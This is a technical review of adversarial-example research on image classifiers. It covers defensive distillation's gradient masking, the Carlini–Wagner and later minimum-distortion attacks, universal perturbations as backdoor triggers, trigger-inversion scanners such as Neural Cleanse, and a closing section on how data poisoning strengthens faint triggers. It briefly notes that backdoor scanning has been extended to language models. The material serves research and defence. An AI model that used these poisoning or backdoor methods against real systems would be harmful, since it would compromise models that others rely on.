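Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one. The small network learns from the large one's probabilities instead of from plain labels, so it can also learn that a badly written 7 looks rather like a 1. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, made this into a defence. They kept both networks the same size and divided every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

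probability of class i = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T).

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 give 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 at T = 1, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at T = 100. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature on the ordinary labels.
2. Record its probabilities for every training image, at the same temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at that temperature.
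4. Use the second network with T set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues hoped that the second network would be smoother, so that an attacker would need a larger change to move its output. They tested this with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), their own earlier method, which alters pixels one pair at a time. They took 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to make the network give each image all nine wrong labels in turn, for 900 attacks per dataset. An attack succeeded if it reached its target by changing at most 112 input values. At T = 100, the success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

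In the original tests, Papernot and colleagues calculated the average size of the gradient for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images on the ordinary network and for 7,908 on the network distilled at T = 100. They took this as evidence that the network had become much less sensitive to its input, but in hindsight it looks like a warning sign. A network that tells cats from dogs cannot have gradients that small everywhere, and the 32-bit arithmetic they used starts to lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸.

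### Why the gradients vanished

During training at T = 100, each logit is divided by 100 before softmax. To produce confident probabilities, the network learns logits about 100 times larger, which is why their total size rises from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits are no longer scaled down. A lead of 5 logits has become a lead of 500, and softmax gives the losing class a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic, this probability rounds to zero, and so does the gradient.

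Papernot and colleagues had argued that a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to the pixels, and that it would stay less sensitive when the temperature was set back to T = 1. The first claim holds only if the logits stay fixed, but training enlarges them to offset the division by T.

Multiplying every logit by 100 does not move the decision boundary. In the linear example, the margin becomes −500 + 300δ₁ + 400δ₂, and the perturbation (0.6, 0.8) still makes the margin exactly zero. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the logits, needs only a smaller trade-off constant c. The smallest workable value drops from 0.4 to 0.004, and the attack's search for c will find it.

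A simpler experiment had already pointed to this cause. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), Carlini and Wagner made small repairs to JSMA, dividing the logits by T before calculating gradients of the softmax output and changing the rule for picking pixels. On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. They warned that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but dividing by a known constant had still removed most of the apparent protection.

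The enlarged logits do not fully explain why attacks failed on distilled networks. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the same division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The original JSMA also failed, although it uses logits and so has no vanishing gradient. They suggested that it gives too much weight to changes among classes that are already very unlikely, and that larger logits make this worse. But multiplying all the logits by the same number would not change JSMA's ranking of pixels, so a distilled network must also differ from an ordinary one in some other way.

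### Distances on ordinary and distilled networks

In their main experiments, Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the Inception v3 network labelled correctly. For the average case, they targeted a random wrong label. They also reported results for the easiest and hardest target for each image, which on ImageNet they chose from 100 random classes.

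All three versions of the attack succeeded on every image, but this figure alone proves little, because they set no limit on distortion. The distances are more informative. These are the averages for random targets:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

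An L2 distortion of 1.76, spread evenly over an MNIST digit, would change each pixel by about 16 brightness steps out of 255. On CIFAR-10, L2 distortions of 0.33 and 0.60 come to about 1.5 and 2.8 steps per colour value. On ImageNet, the average L2 distortion was 0.96, or less than half a step per value.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "added almost no value". That is fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80%. Even that increase is much smaller than the one Papernot and colleagues had reported for the defence, where the share of an MNIST image an attacker must alter rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. They had measured this with JSMA, the attack that distillation disabled. With Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, the number of altered pixels rose only from 16 to 19.

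On MNIST, the distillation temperature, supposedly the source of the protection, made no difference to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. They trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, and JSMA's success fell sharply, as before. But the average distance that their L2 attack found had a correlation of −0.05 with temperature.

### Comparisons with earlier attacks

The new attack's lead over its predecessors depended heavily on the norm. Under L0, it needed 16 pixel changes on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, while the better of two versions of JSMA needed 45 and 58. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because it considers every pair of pixels. The new L0 attack made the ImageNet classifier output randomly chosen target classes by changing 410 pixels on average, or about 0.5% of the image.

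For L2, the main rival was DeepFool, which treats the network as linear, jumps to the nearest boundary of that simplified network and repeats the step until the label changes. DeepFool cannot aim at a chosen class, so Carlini and Wagner compared it with their own results for the easiest target:

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner, L2 | DeepFool, L2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
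| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 |

The fivefold gap on CIFAR-10 is probably due largely to their implementation of DeepFool. Rony and colleagues later used another implementation on a CIFAR-10 network of the same design and measured perturbation sizes of 0.180 for DeepFool and 0.154 for Carlini–Wagner.

The L∞ results were much closer. The iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, a close relative of PGD, almost always succeeded, with average distortions of 0.19 on MNIST and 0.014 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.16 and 0.013 for the new attack. For the easiest CIFAR-10 target, the iterative method's distortion was smaller, at 0.0078 against 0.0092, although Carlini and Wagner wrote that their attacks were "never worse". The non-iterative version reached a random target for only 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images.

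Carlini and Wagner's L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than the iterative gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner gave no exact timings because they had optimised some of the programs and not others. No attack took more than a few minutes per image. That speed is fine for someone who wants a handful of adversarial examples, but it is a serious obstacle for a defender who wants to generate new ones at every step of training.

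### Transfer and the confidence parameter

An attacker can also avoid using a defended network's gradients by attacking an undefended network and hoping that the adversarial examples transfer. Carlini and Wagner therefore proposed testing any defence a second way, by making examples that an ordinary network misclassifies with high confidence and checking whether they also fool the defended one.

Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. They ran the L2 attack on one network, raising the confidence parameter κ from 0 to 40, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily until κ reached about 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40.

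In the linear example, raising κ from 0 to 5 doubled the length of the perturbation from 1 to 2. If a second network changes its label at a length of 1.3 in the same direction, only the longer perturbation fools it. Raising κ therefore makes the perturbation more likely to fool other networks, but also increases the distortion. The value 20 has no special meaning for networks with larger or smaller logits.

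The transfer test exposed distillation's weakness in a second way, since it needed no gradient from the distilled network. *Extending Defensive Distillation*, a 2017 follow-up, accepts that attackers can evade the defence and proposes a variant to address its failures. It also notes that other defences share the underlying problem, known as gradient masking, in which the network has no useful gradients to follow but adversarial examples still exist nearby.

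Gradient masking turned out to be common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on it. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The paper lists several warning signs of gradient masking. One, which distillation had clearly shown, is that attacks work better without the defended network's gradients than with them. Others are that one-step attacks beat iterative ones and that success rates stay below 100% however large a perturbation is allowed.

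Reading logits is not enough against defences that insert a step with no usable derivative, such as converting each brightness value into a row of zeros and ones. The attack in *Obfuscated Gradients* runs the network normally but calculates the gradient as if a smooth approximation had replaced that step. The paper combined this method with PGD for L∞ and the Carlini–Wagner weighted sum for L2, but it describes the exact optimiser as far less important than using an iterative attack at all.

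### How close the attack comes to the true minimum

Every distance so far is an upper limit on the smallest change that works. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured the gap between such limits and the true minimum on a network small enough for mathematical proof. They used Reluplex, a program that verifies properties of networks built from linear steps and ReLUs (functions that replace negative numbers with zero). Given an image, a target and a distance, Reluplex either proves that no adversarial example lies within that distance or returns one. They repeated the query at different distances to find the minimum to within 0.001.

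Their network read MNIST digits with 97% accuracy and had fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They attacked 10 images with all nine wrong labels, under L∞ and under L1, which is the sum of the absolute changes. They repeated the experiment on a copy that had undergone adversarial training with PGD. Many searches ran out of time, and these are the results for those that finished:

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Carlini–Wagner distance | Proven minimum | Average improvement |
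|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six cases are too few for a conclusion, as Carlini and colleagues say. Elsewhere, the attack's perturbations were within about 12% of the minimum size on average. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a worse local minimum. Gradient descent found the proven minimum after a small initial step towards it, but random steps did not help much, so random restarts offer only limited protection against a bad result.

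These figures have three limits. On the ordinary network, the searches that finished were the easier ones, with an average L∞ distance of 0.042 compared with 0.063 over all 90. The experiment also left out the L2 version of the attack, which is mostly responsible for the attack's reputation. Reluplex could handle networks of only a few hundred neurons, so the 12% may not hold for a photograph classifier.

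The same experiment shows what real robustness looks like. On the 35 cases that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average proven minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can undo that result for those images and that network. Distillation never had evidence of this kind behind it. (In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training actually brought the nearest adversarial example closer.)

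For larger networks, the best available check is to run several attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. Rony and colleagues did this on MNIST with Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and their own DDN attack. On an ordinary network, Carlini–Wagner's average distance was 1.396 and the combined average was 1.378, a difference of about 1%. On an adversarially trained network, the averages were 2.08 and 1.69, so Carlini–Wagner's was at least 23% too high. A defender who relied on that attack alone would have overestimated the network's robustness.

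### Faster minimum-distortion attacks

DDN drops the constant c and adjusts the size of the perturbation directly. Rony and colleagues compared it with a full Carlini–Wagner search, accepting any wrong label. The table gives the mean L2 distance for 1,000 images from each dataset:

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner | Gradient calculations | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 54,007 | 1.456 | 1.424 |
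| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 36,009 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 21,309 | 0.383 | 0.362 |

On MNIST, DDN's perturbations are within 5% of the size of Carlini–Wagner's, with about one five-hundredth of the gradient calculations. Carlini–Wagner's are also slightly smaller for chosen targets on CIFAR-10, at 0.280 against 0.287. DDN's lead on ImageNet is less certain, because Carlini and Wagner reported an average of 0.32 on the same type of network. They got this by attacking 100 target classes per image and keeping the closest result, a more thorough search that takes 100 times as much computation.

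Several later methods also avoid a separate run for every value of c. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB, 2020) repeatedly approximates the nearby boundary as flat and moves onto it, staying as close to the original image as it can. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN, 2021) extends the growing and shrinking budget to other norms. ALMA and PDPGD, both from 2021, keep a weighted sum like Carlini and Wagner's but adjust the weight during the search.

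With so many attacks, each tested by its inventors under different conditions, rankings became hard to trust. AttackBench, the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks with the same limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image. For every image, they recorded the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. They then scored each attack by

(B − A) / (B − A*),

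where A is the area under the curve of the network's accuracy against the distortion budget, A* is the same area for the best perturbations combined, and B is the area if the attack never succeeded. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known result on every image.

DDN led the L2 ranking for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Carlini–Wagner was outside the top five on both. Its scores on the five CIFAR-10 models varied widely with the model and with the software library:

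| CIFAR-10 model | Best Carlini–Wagner version | Worst Carlini–Wagner version | Best DDN version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.0% | 65.3% | 98.0% |
| Certified defence | 60.3% | 44.0% | 88.7% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 95.2% | 44.8% | 98.0% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 95.5% | 68.8% | 96.6% |
| Obfuscated gradients | 79.0% | 58.0% | 83.2% |

On three of the five models, a good implementation of the 2016 attack comes within about three points of DDN, but a poor one can lose half the score. One library calculates the gradients of the two logits separately, so each step uses more of the allowance. A weak result "against Carlini–Wagner" may therefore be due more to the software than to the network.

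The limit of 2,000 passes also hurts this attack more than most, because Cinà and colleagues had to run it for fewer steps than usual. The benchmark shows which attack does best with a modest number of passes, which is what most users need to know, but not how the original attack would rank without a limit.

The L∞ version compares worst with newer attacks. Its overall CIFAR-10 score of 62.5% put it among the five weakest, and one implementation scored 0.6% on an adversarially trained model. Two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, led the L∞ ranking. APGD works within a fixed budget, but Cinà and colleagues turned it into a minimum-distortion attack by searching for the smallest budget at which it succeeded. Adapted this way, it tied with the best DDN version under L2 on CIFAR-10, with 92.9% each. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's attack, nearly all of the leading attacks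 rescale the gradient so that its size does not determine the step size. Few use Adam, the optimizer Carlini and Wagner chose.

No single attack reached 100%, and some of the newer ones did much worse on the model with obfuscated gradients. Under L2, FAB scored about 97% on the undefended model but 1% on the one with obfuscated gradients. ALMA scored 98.4% on one adversarially trained model, the highest of any attack, but only 37.6% on the model with obfuscated gradients. Running two or three different attacks is therefore safer than relying on the newest one.

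### When to use it now

Recent evaluations mostly use PGD and related attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* tested LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. It used untargeted PGD, which tries to make an answer wrong without aiming for a particular wrong answer. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate without an attack but lost less accuracy under attack, particularly when larger perturbations were allowed.

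PGD suits such a test, which measures how much accuracy a model loses at a stated budget, because it needs only a loss to increase. The Carlini–Wagner attack needs a clear definition of success, which is easy to give for ten image classes and much harder for a free-text answer that could be wrong in many ways. Its margin loss would also need adapting, since the model chooses a whole sequence of words. Repeated searches over c take a lot of compute on a model with billions of parameters.

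PGD-type attacks are better when the perturbation budget is fixed in advance, when the norm is L∞, or when the attack has to run many times, as in adversarial training. DDN and FMN are the natural attacks to try first when someone needs the smallest L2 change and has limited computing time.

The original attack therefore has a narrower role. It is still a good choice for a long search for a small L2 perturbation on a few images, especially when the results must be comparable with the many papers that used it. It is also useful to run alongside DDN, because the two can find different perturbations. An attacker who has only a surrogate model can raise the confidence parameter, which adds some distortion but makes the perturbation more likely to transfer. PGD can gain the same feature by using the logit margin as its loss, and many later attacks adopted that loss without the rest of the original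 method.

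## One perturbation for many images: the attack tested as a trigger generator

The Carlini–Wagner attack fits its perturbation to one image, so the perturbation may not work on others. To make a trigger, the attacker can search for a single perturbation that changes the model's labels for a set of images, and hope that it also works on new ones.

### Why a perturbation for one image fails on others

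In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) compared several perturbations, scaled to the same L2 norm, on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. At a norm of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale, or about 5 brightness steps per colour value, a perturbation designed to work across many images changed the label of 85% of validation images, compared with 10% for a random perturbation. Perturbations made for a single image changed far fewer labels than the shared one, and so did the sum of many such perturbations, so adding up one-image results is not enough to make a trigger.

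*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) offers an explanation based on comparing a network's logits for an image alone, a perturbation alone and the two together. With a shared perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", the combined logits closely followed those of the perturbation alone, as if the photograph were background noise. With a perturbation that PGD had made for one image, the combined logits had little relation to those of the perturbation alone. The paper concludes that a one-image perturbation forms the target's features only in combination with its image, while a shared perturbation contains those features by itself.

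### The shared objective

The change to the attack is short to write down. For images x₁ to xₙ, the attacker searches for one δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · Σᵢ f(xᵢ + δ).

With κ = 0, f is zero for every image already classified as the target label, so only the remaining images affect the update to δ. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that attacks with this kind of margin loss extend to universal perturbations.

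The tanh substitution needs some adjustment. In the original attack, it sets each pixel's final value, but adding the same δ to different images gives different final values, some of which may fall outside the valid range. The attacker can clip each altered image or have the trigger overwrite pixels with the same values in every image.

Suppose three images share the margin gradient (3, 4) from the linear example, and the target trails by 1, 3 and 5 logits. Attacked separately, they need perturbations of length 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. A shared δ of length 0.6 raises every margin by 3, which moves the first image past the boundary, brings the second to it, and leaves the third 2 logits short. Fooling all three takes a length of 1.0, five times what the easiest image needs. The hardest image determines the length of the shared trigger, so an attacker who gives up on the third can make the trigger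 40% shorter.

The trade-off constant c now also affects how many images the trigger fools. Each image that has not yet changed its label adds 5c to the push, so the push weakens as images cross the boundary. With c = 0.2, the search settles on a trigger of length 0.6, which fools two of the three images. With c = 0.3, the length rises to 0.75, but the trigger still fools only two. It fools all three only when c is at least 0.4. The attacker therefore has to decide what share of the images the trigger must fool before searching over c.

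So far the images differ only in how far the target trails, but their gradients may also point in different directions. Suppose the target trails by 5 logits on each of two images, whose gradients are (3, 4) and (4, −3). Separately, each image needs a perturbation of length 1, but the shortest perturbation that works for both is (1.4, 0.2), of length about 1.41. If the gradients were (3, 4) and (−3, −4), no shared perturbation would work, because anything that helped with one image would hurt equally with the other.

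### What sharing costs on real networks

On real networks the gradients agree enough for sharing to work, but it is expensive. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a shared perturbation would need a norm of about 20,000 on ImageNet if the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations. Their formula for this estimate implies that a typical image alone needs a norm of only about 50. The shared perturbation of 2,000 is thus a tenth of what unrelated boundaries would require, but some 40 times the one-image distance. (The 40 is rough, since their method looks for a shared perturbation within a preset norm and not for the smallest one.)

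They built the perturbation with DeepFool, not the Carlini–Wagner attack. For each image that still had its original label, they found the smallest extra change that would alter the label, added it to the shared perturbation and projected the total back into the budget. Any wrong label counted as success, which is easier than producing the one chosen label that most triggers need.

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, came closer to the shared objective. They combined a distortion penalty with a margin loss adapted from Carlini and Wagner, including κ, which they set to 0. Their loss uses log-probabilities instead of logits, but the margin is the same because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits. Their search method differed in that they trained a second network to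 turn random numbers into perturbations, and gradually raised the size of its output towards a fixed limit.

With an L∞ limit of 10 brightness steps, three ImageNet classifiers mislabelled 77% to 88% of the altered validation images, compared with 74% to 88% for Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method. With an L2 limit, the new method did slightly worse on two of the three classifiers. These error rates include mistakes that the attacks did not cause, since the same classifiers mislabel 22% to 29% of unaltered images.

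The best evidence for a chosen target comes from *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, which averages the Carlini–Wagner margin loss over batches of images. With "sea lion" as the target and changes limited to 10 steps per value, the share of images given that label by untampered networks was 57.6% on AlexNet, 57.9% on GoogLeNet, 80.3% on VGG-16, 75.5% on VGG-19 and 71.4% on ResNet-152. The method uses the attack's loss and the Adam optimiser but rescales δ to the full budget after each step, so it doesn't search for the faintest trigger.

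The paper's main experiments used a close variant of this loss. Photographs from unrelated collections worked almost as well for making the perturbations as ImageNet's training images, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's data. But the perturbations rarely caused another network to output the chosen label. One made on VGG-19 led VGG-16 to label 44.5% of images "sea lion", and one made on VGG-16 did so for 13.7% of images on VGG-19. The share was below 2% for every other pair of networks.

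### Trigger inversion and Neural Cleanse

Defenders also search for shared patterns, using trigger inversion to look for a small pattern that acts as a trigger in a suspect model. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) developed the method that most later ones build on. They reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut to its target label. If a trigger covering 16 pixels sends every image to that label, the smallest pattern that does so cannot be larger than 16 pixels. For a label without a backdoor, the pattern has to overcome the real differences between classes, so it usually needs to be much larger.

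Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger with a pattern p and a mask m. The pattern gives each pixel's colour, and the mask says how much of that colour to use:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p.

A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel, 0 leaves it alone, and 0.1 keeps 90% of the original. For each label t, the defender uses a set of clean images to minimise

cross-entropy(x′, t) + λ · Σ m,

where Σ m is the sum of the mask values. The program adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images get label t. The weighted sum resembles the Carlini–Wagner objective, but the loss is cross-entropy and the penalty applies to the mask.

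The defender then looks for a label whose trigger is unusually small. A trigger's anomaly index is the distance between its size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. Suppose the triggers for five labels have sizes 20, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median size is 90, the distances from it are 70, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and their median is 10. The smallest trigger has an index of 70 / 14.8, or about 4.7. Neural Cleanse treats a small trigger with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

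Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean one had an index below 2, though the method also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 labels on one face-recognition model. Trigger inversion finds a small pattern that works, and this pattern did not always match the attacker's trigger. On the digit-recognition model, the trigger had a size of 16 and the search found a pattern of size 12 in the same place. On a face-recognition model whose trigger had a size of 3,481, it found a pattern of size 311 in a different part of the image.

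### Tao and colleagues' test of the L0 attack

In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested the Carlini–Wagner attack directly as a trigger generator. They adapted the L0 version, which alternates between running the L2 attack and removing unimportant pixels, to optimise one perturbation over a set of images. Their version keeps the squared distance, the margin loss, κ and a tanh function, and overwrites each remaining pixel with a value shared by all the images.

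They compared the attack with Neural Cleanse, with a universal perturbation under an L∞ limit of 8/255, and with their own new method. The main comparisons used clean models, so the resulting patterns are natural triggers, which exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training. Each pattern had to make the model classify images from one victim class as one target class, which is easier than making it classify every image as the target.

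Their own method responded to a weakness in Neural Cleanse. Because the mask multiplies the pattern, a small mask value shrinks the pattern's gradient at that pixel, so the two are hard to optimise together. On a CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse often ended with hundreds of mask values between 0 and 0.1. One trigger changed 725 pixels and had an ASR of 66%. The ASR fell quickly once they had cut the trigger to about 150 pixels, so many of the tiny changes were necessary.

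The two-tanh method drops the mask and gives each colour value two variables, b₊ for brightening and b₋ for darkening:

x′ = clip( x + ½(tanh(b₊) + 1) · 255 − ½(tanh(b₋) + 1) · 255 ).

Each tanh term changes the value by less than one brightness step at b = −3 and by about 254 steps at b = 3. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so the search tends to settle on either almost no change or almost the largest possible change. A second penalty, also built from tanh functions, approximates the number of changed pixels. The loss is cross-entropy.

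A single tanh covering both increases and decreases in pixel values would put "no change" at the steepest point of the curve, where the search is unlikely to settle. In a test of this version on one CIFAR-10 pair, the trigger changed all 1,024 pixels, compared with 39 for the full method. Carlini and Wagner use tanh for a different purpose, to keep pixel values valid, so the two methods are similar mostly in their formulas.

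On ImageNet, they gave every method the same 50 images of the victim class and tested the triggers on validation images that the search had not used. In the example they illustrate, the aim was to make a ResNet-50 network label loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. The adapted Carlini–Wagner attack took 1,080 minutes and changed about 2,000 pixels, and its trigger fooled none of the unseen turtles. The two-tanh method took 4 minutes, changed 822 pixels and had an ASR of 70%. Averages over all eight pairs of classes in the main comparison show the same pattern:

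| Method | Minutes | Pixels changed (of 50,176) | ASR on unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Carlini–Wagner L0 | 968 | 1,605 | 1% |
| Universal perturbation, L∞ | 22 | 50,174 | 6% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9 | 26,473 | 42% |
| Two-tanh | 4 | 578 | 62% |

The CIFAR-10 results are less one-sided. On average over all 90 pairs of classes, the adapted attack's ASR was 28.28% lower than the two-tanh method's, its triggers were 17.25% larger, and it took about 11 times as long. For some pairs, such as bird to plane, the two methods found triggers of the same size. For plane to bird, the adapted attack's trigger was 131% larger and its ASR was 50%, compared with 79% for the two-tanh method.

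Since the two-tanh method averaged 78%, the adapted attack must have averaged about 50% if the 28.28% is a difference in percentage points, or about 56% if it is a relative difference. Neural Cleanse averaged 66% with its full triggers but 40% when Tao and colleagues cut them to the size of the two-tanh ones. The adapted attack was therefore probably the second-best method on CIFAR-10 when only a few pixels may change.

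### Why the adapted attack did badly

Tao and colleagues blame the way the attack removes pixels. It has to calculate each pixel's importance on every image and sort the results, which takes a lot of time and memory. They used only 50 ImageNet images because of the memory required. The attack also never restores a pixel it has removed, whereas the two-tanh method can restore one at any point in the search.

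This explains the time and the larger triggers better than it explains an ASR near zero. The adapted attack was supposed to fool 90% of the 50 images it trained on, so its ImageNet triggers seem to have fitted those images without generalizing to others. The margin loss may have contributed, because with κ = 0 it provides no extra margin for new images. In the linear example, a shared δ of length 1.0 is just enough for the image that trails by 5 logits but fails on an unseen image that trails by 5.5. Setting κ = 1 would lengthen δ to 1.2 and fool both. The other methods use cross-entropy, which provides some extra margin without κ.

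The small number of images probably mattered too. The universal perturbation in the same test averaged only 6%, although similar perturbations got 58% to 80% of images classified as "sea lion" in the 2020 experiments, which used much larger collections and a slightly larger budget. On CIFAR-10, with 100 images and an easier classification task, Tao and colleagues' universal perturbation averaged 68%. The two-tanh method still worked with fifty images, so its advantage is real, but the ImageNet result is weak evidence about what the Carlini–Wagner objective could do with more images or a higher κ.

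### Scanning models for backdoors

A method that finds smaller triggers should also help a defender who relies on trigger size. Tao and colleagues added theirs to K-Arm, a scanner described in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021). K-Arm saves time by repeatedly picking the most promising label, the one whose trigger has been shrinking fastest. Tao and colleagues tested the combination on 300 models, half of them clean, taking 100 from each of three rounds of TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection. Accuracy stayed at 85% in one round and rose from 91% to 92% and from 87% to 89% in the others, a net gain of three correct verdicts in 300.

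The improvement was clearer on WaNet, a backdoor that uses slight warping as its trigger. On four WaNet models, Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, below the threshold of 2. The two-tanh method gave 2.25 to 3.15 and flagged all four. It also flagged a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger was a faint pattern over the whole image, with an index of 2.28, against 0.77 for Neural Cleanse. These comparisons cover only backdoored models, so they don't measure false alarms.

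Later work found limits to scanning by trigger size. *BEAGLE* (2023) argues that an inversion method that works on one kind of attack may fail on another, so a scanner does poorly if the defender doesn't know what to look for. *Universal Soldier* (2023) notes that on larger datasets, a model's ordinary class features can produce perturbations about as small as a real trigger. Researchers have since extended trigger inversion to language models, where the trigger is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and can't change by small amounts. *CSO-LLM* (2026) ranks single tokens for each suspected target, keeps the best candidates, extends them one token at a time, and stops when a longer trigger no longer improves the score enough.

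### What the pixel count leaves open

Tao and colleagues measured size by the number of changed pixels. This suits a sticker or a small patch, but it is a poor guide to how faint a trigger is. The two-tanh method pushes each changed pixel towards the largest possible change, so a trigger of 822 pixels is a scattering of strongly coloured dots. Other norms could reverse the ranking. For example, changing 800 values by 200 brightness steps each gives an L2 distortion of about 5,700, while changing 26,000 values by 10 steps each gives about 1,600.

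Their test therefore doesn't show how well the L2 or L∞ version would make faint triggers. The L2 version has no pixel-removal step, so it avoids the fault they identified. It would still have the drawback of using one perturbation for many images, and it might still overfit the training images.

Tao and colleagues' baseline appears to be the only published test of the whole attack as a trigger generator, though less prominent ones may exist. Other researchers have used only its margin loss. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang et al. (2020) sum this loss over a handful of clean images to find one mask and pattern that changes the labels of images outside a suspected class but not those of images in it. They then make a separate perturbation for each image, aimed at the suspected class, and compare the network's internal responses to the shared and separate perturbations.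 If the class is a backdoor's target, both should exploit the same shortcut and produce similar responses. The detector doesn't depend on the size of the trigger, but Tao and colleagues list its accuracy on the three TrojAI rounds as 60%, 65% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

Universal perturbations have also served as triggers without the Carlini–Wagner loss. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) computes one on CLIP, a public model trained on images and captions, so that an attacker with little training data can plant it in another model. According to the paper, strengthening a flaw a model already has is easier than teaching it a new one.

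## Faint triggers learned through retraining

A universal perturbation has to work on a fixed model, which is largely why it has to be so large. An attacker who can also influence the model's training can use a fainter pattern that only moves inputs part of the way towards the target class, because retraining teaches the model to respond to it more strongly.

### What retraining adds

In the linear example, the target trails by 1, 3 and 5 logits on three images that share the margin gradient (3, 4). The perturbation δ = (0.36, 0.48) has length 0.6 and raises every margin by 3 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.48 = 3, which leaves the third image 2 logits short. On a fixed model, the attacker would need a δ of length 1 to close that gap.

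Suppose the attacker instead adds δ to some training images, gives them the target label and has the model retrained on them. Guo and colleagues write the loss in such poisoned training as a sum of two parts:

Σ loss(clean image, true label) + Σ loss(triggered image, target label).

The second part stays large as long as triggered images keep their old labels, so training changes the weights until the model responds more strongly to δ. If the gradient grows to (5, 6.67), the same δ raises every margin by 5 × 0.36 + 6.67 × 0.48 = 5. That brings the third image to the boundary, and any further increase flips all three.

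An arbitrary trigger of the same length can also work, but training must then produce the entire response. For example, the perturbation (0.48, −0.36) also has length 0.6, but it raises the margin by 3 × 0.48 − 4 × 0.36 = 0. To bring the response up to 5, training must add a vector of length 5 / 0.6, or about 8.3, to the gradient. With the optimised trigger, the added vector only needs a length of 2 / 0.6, or about 3.3.

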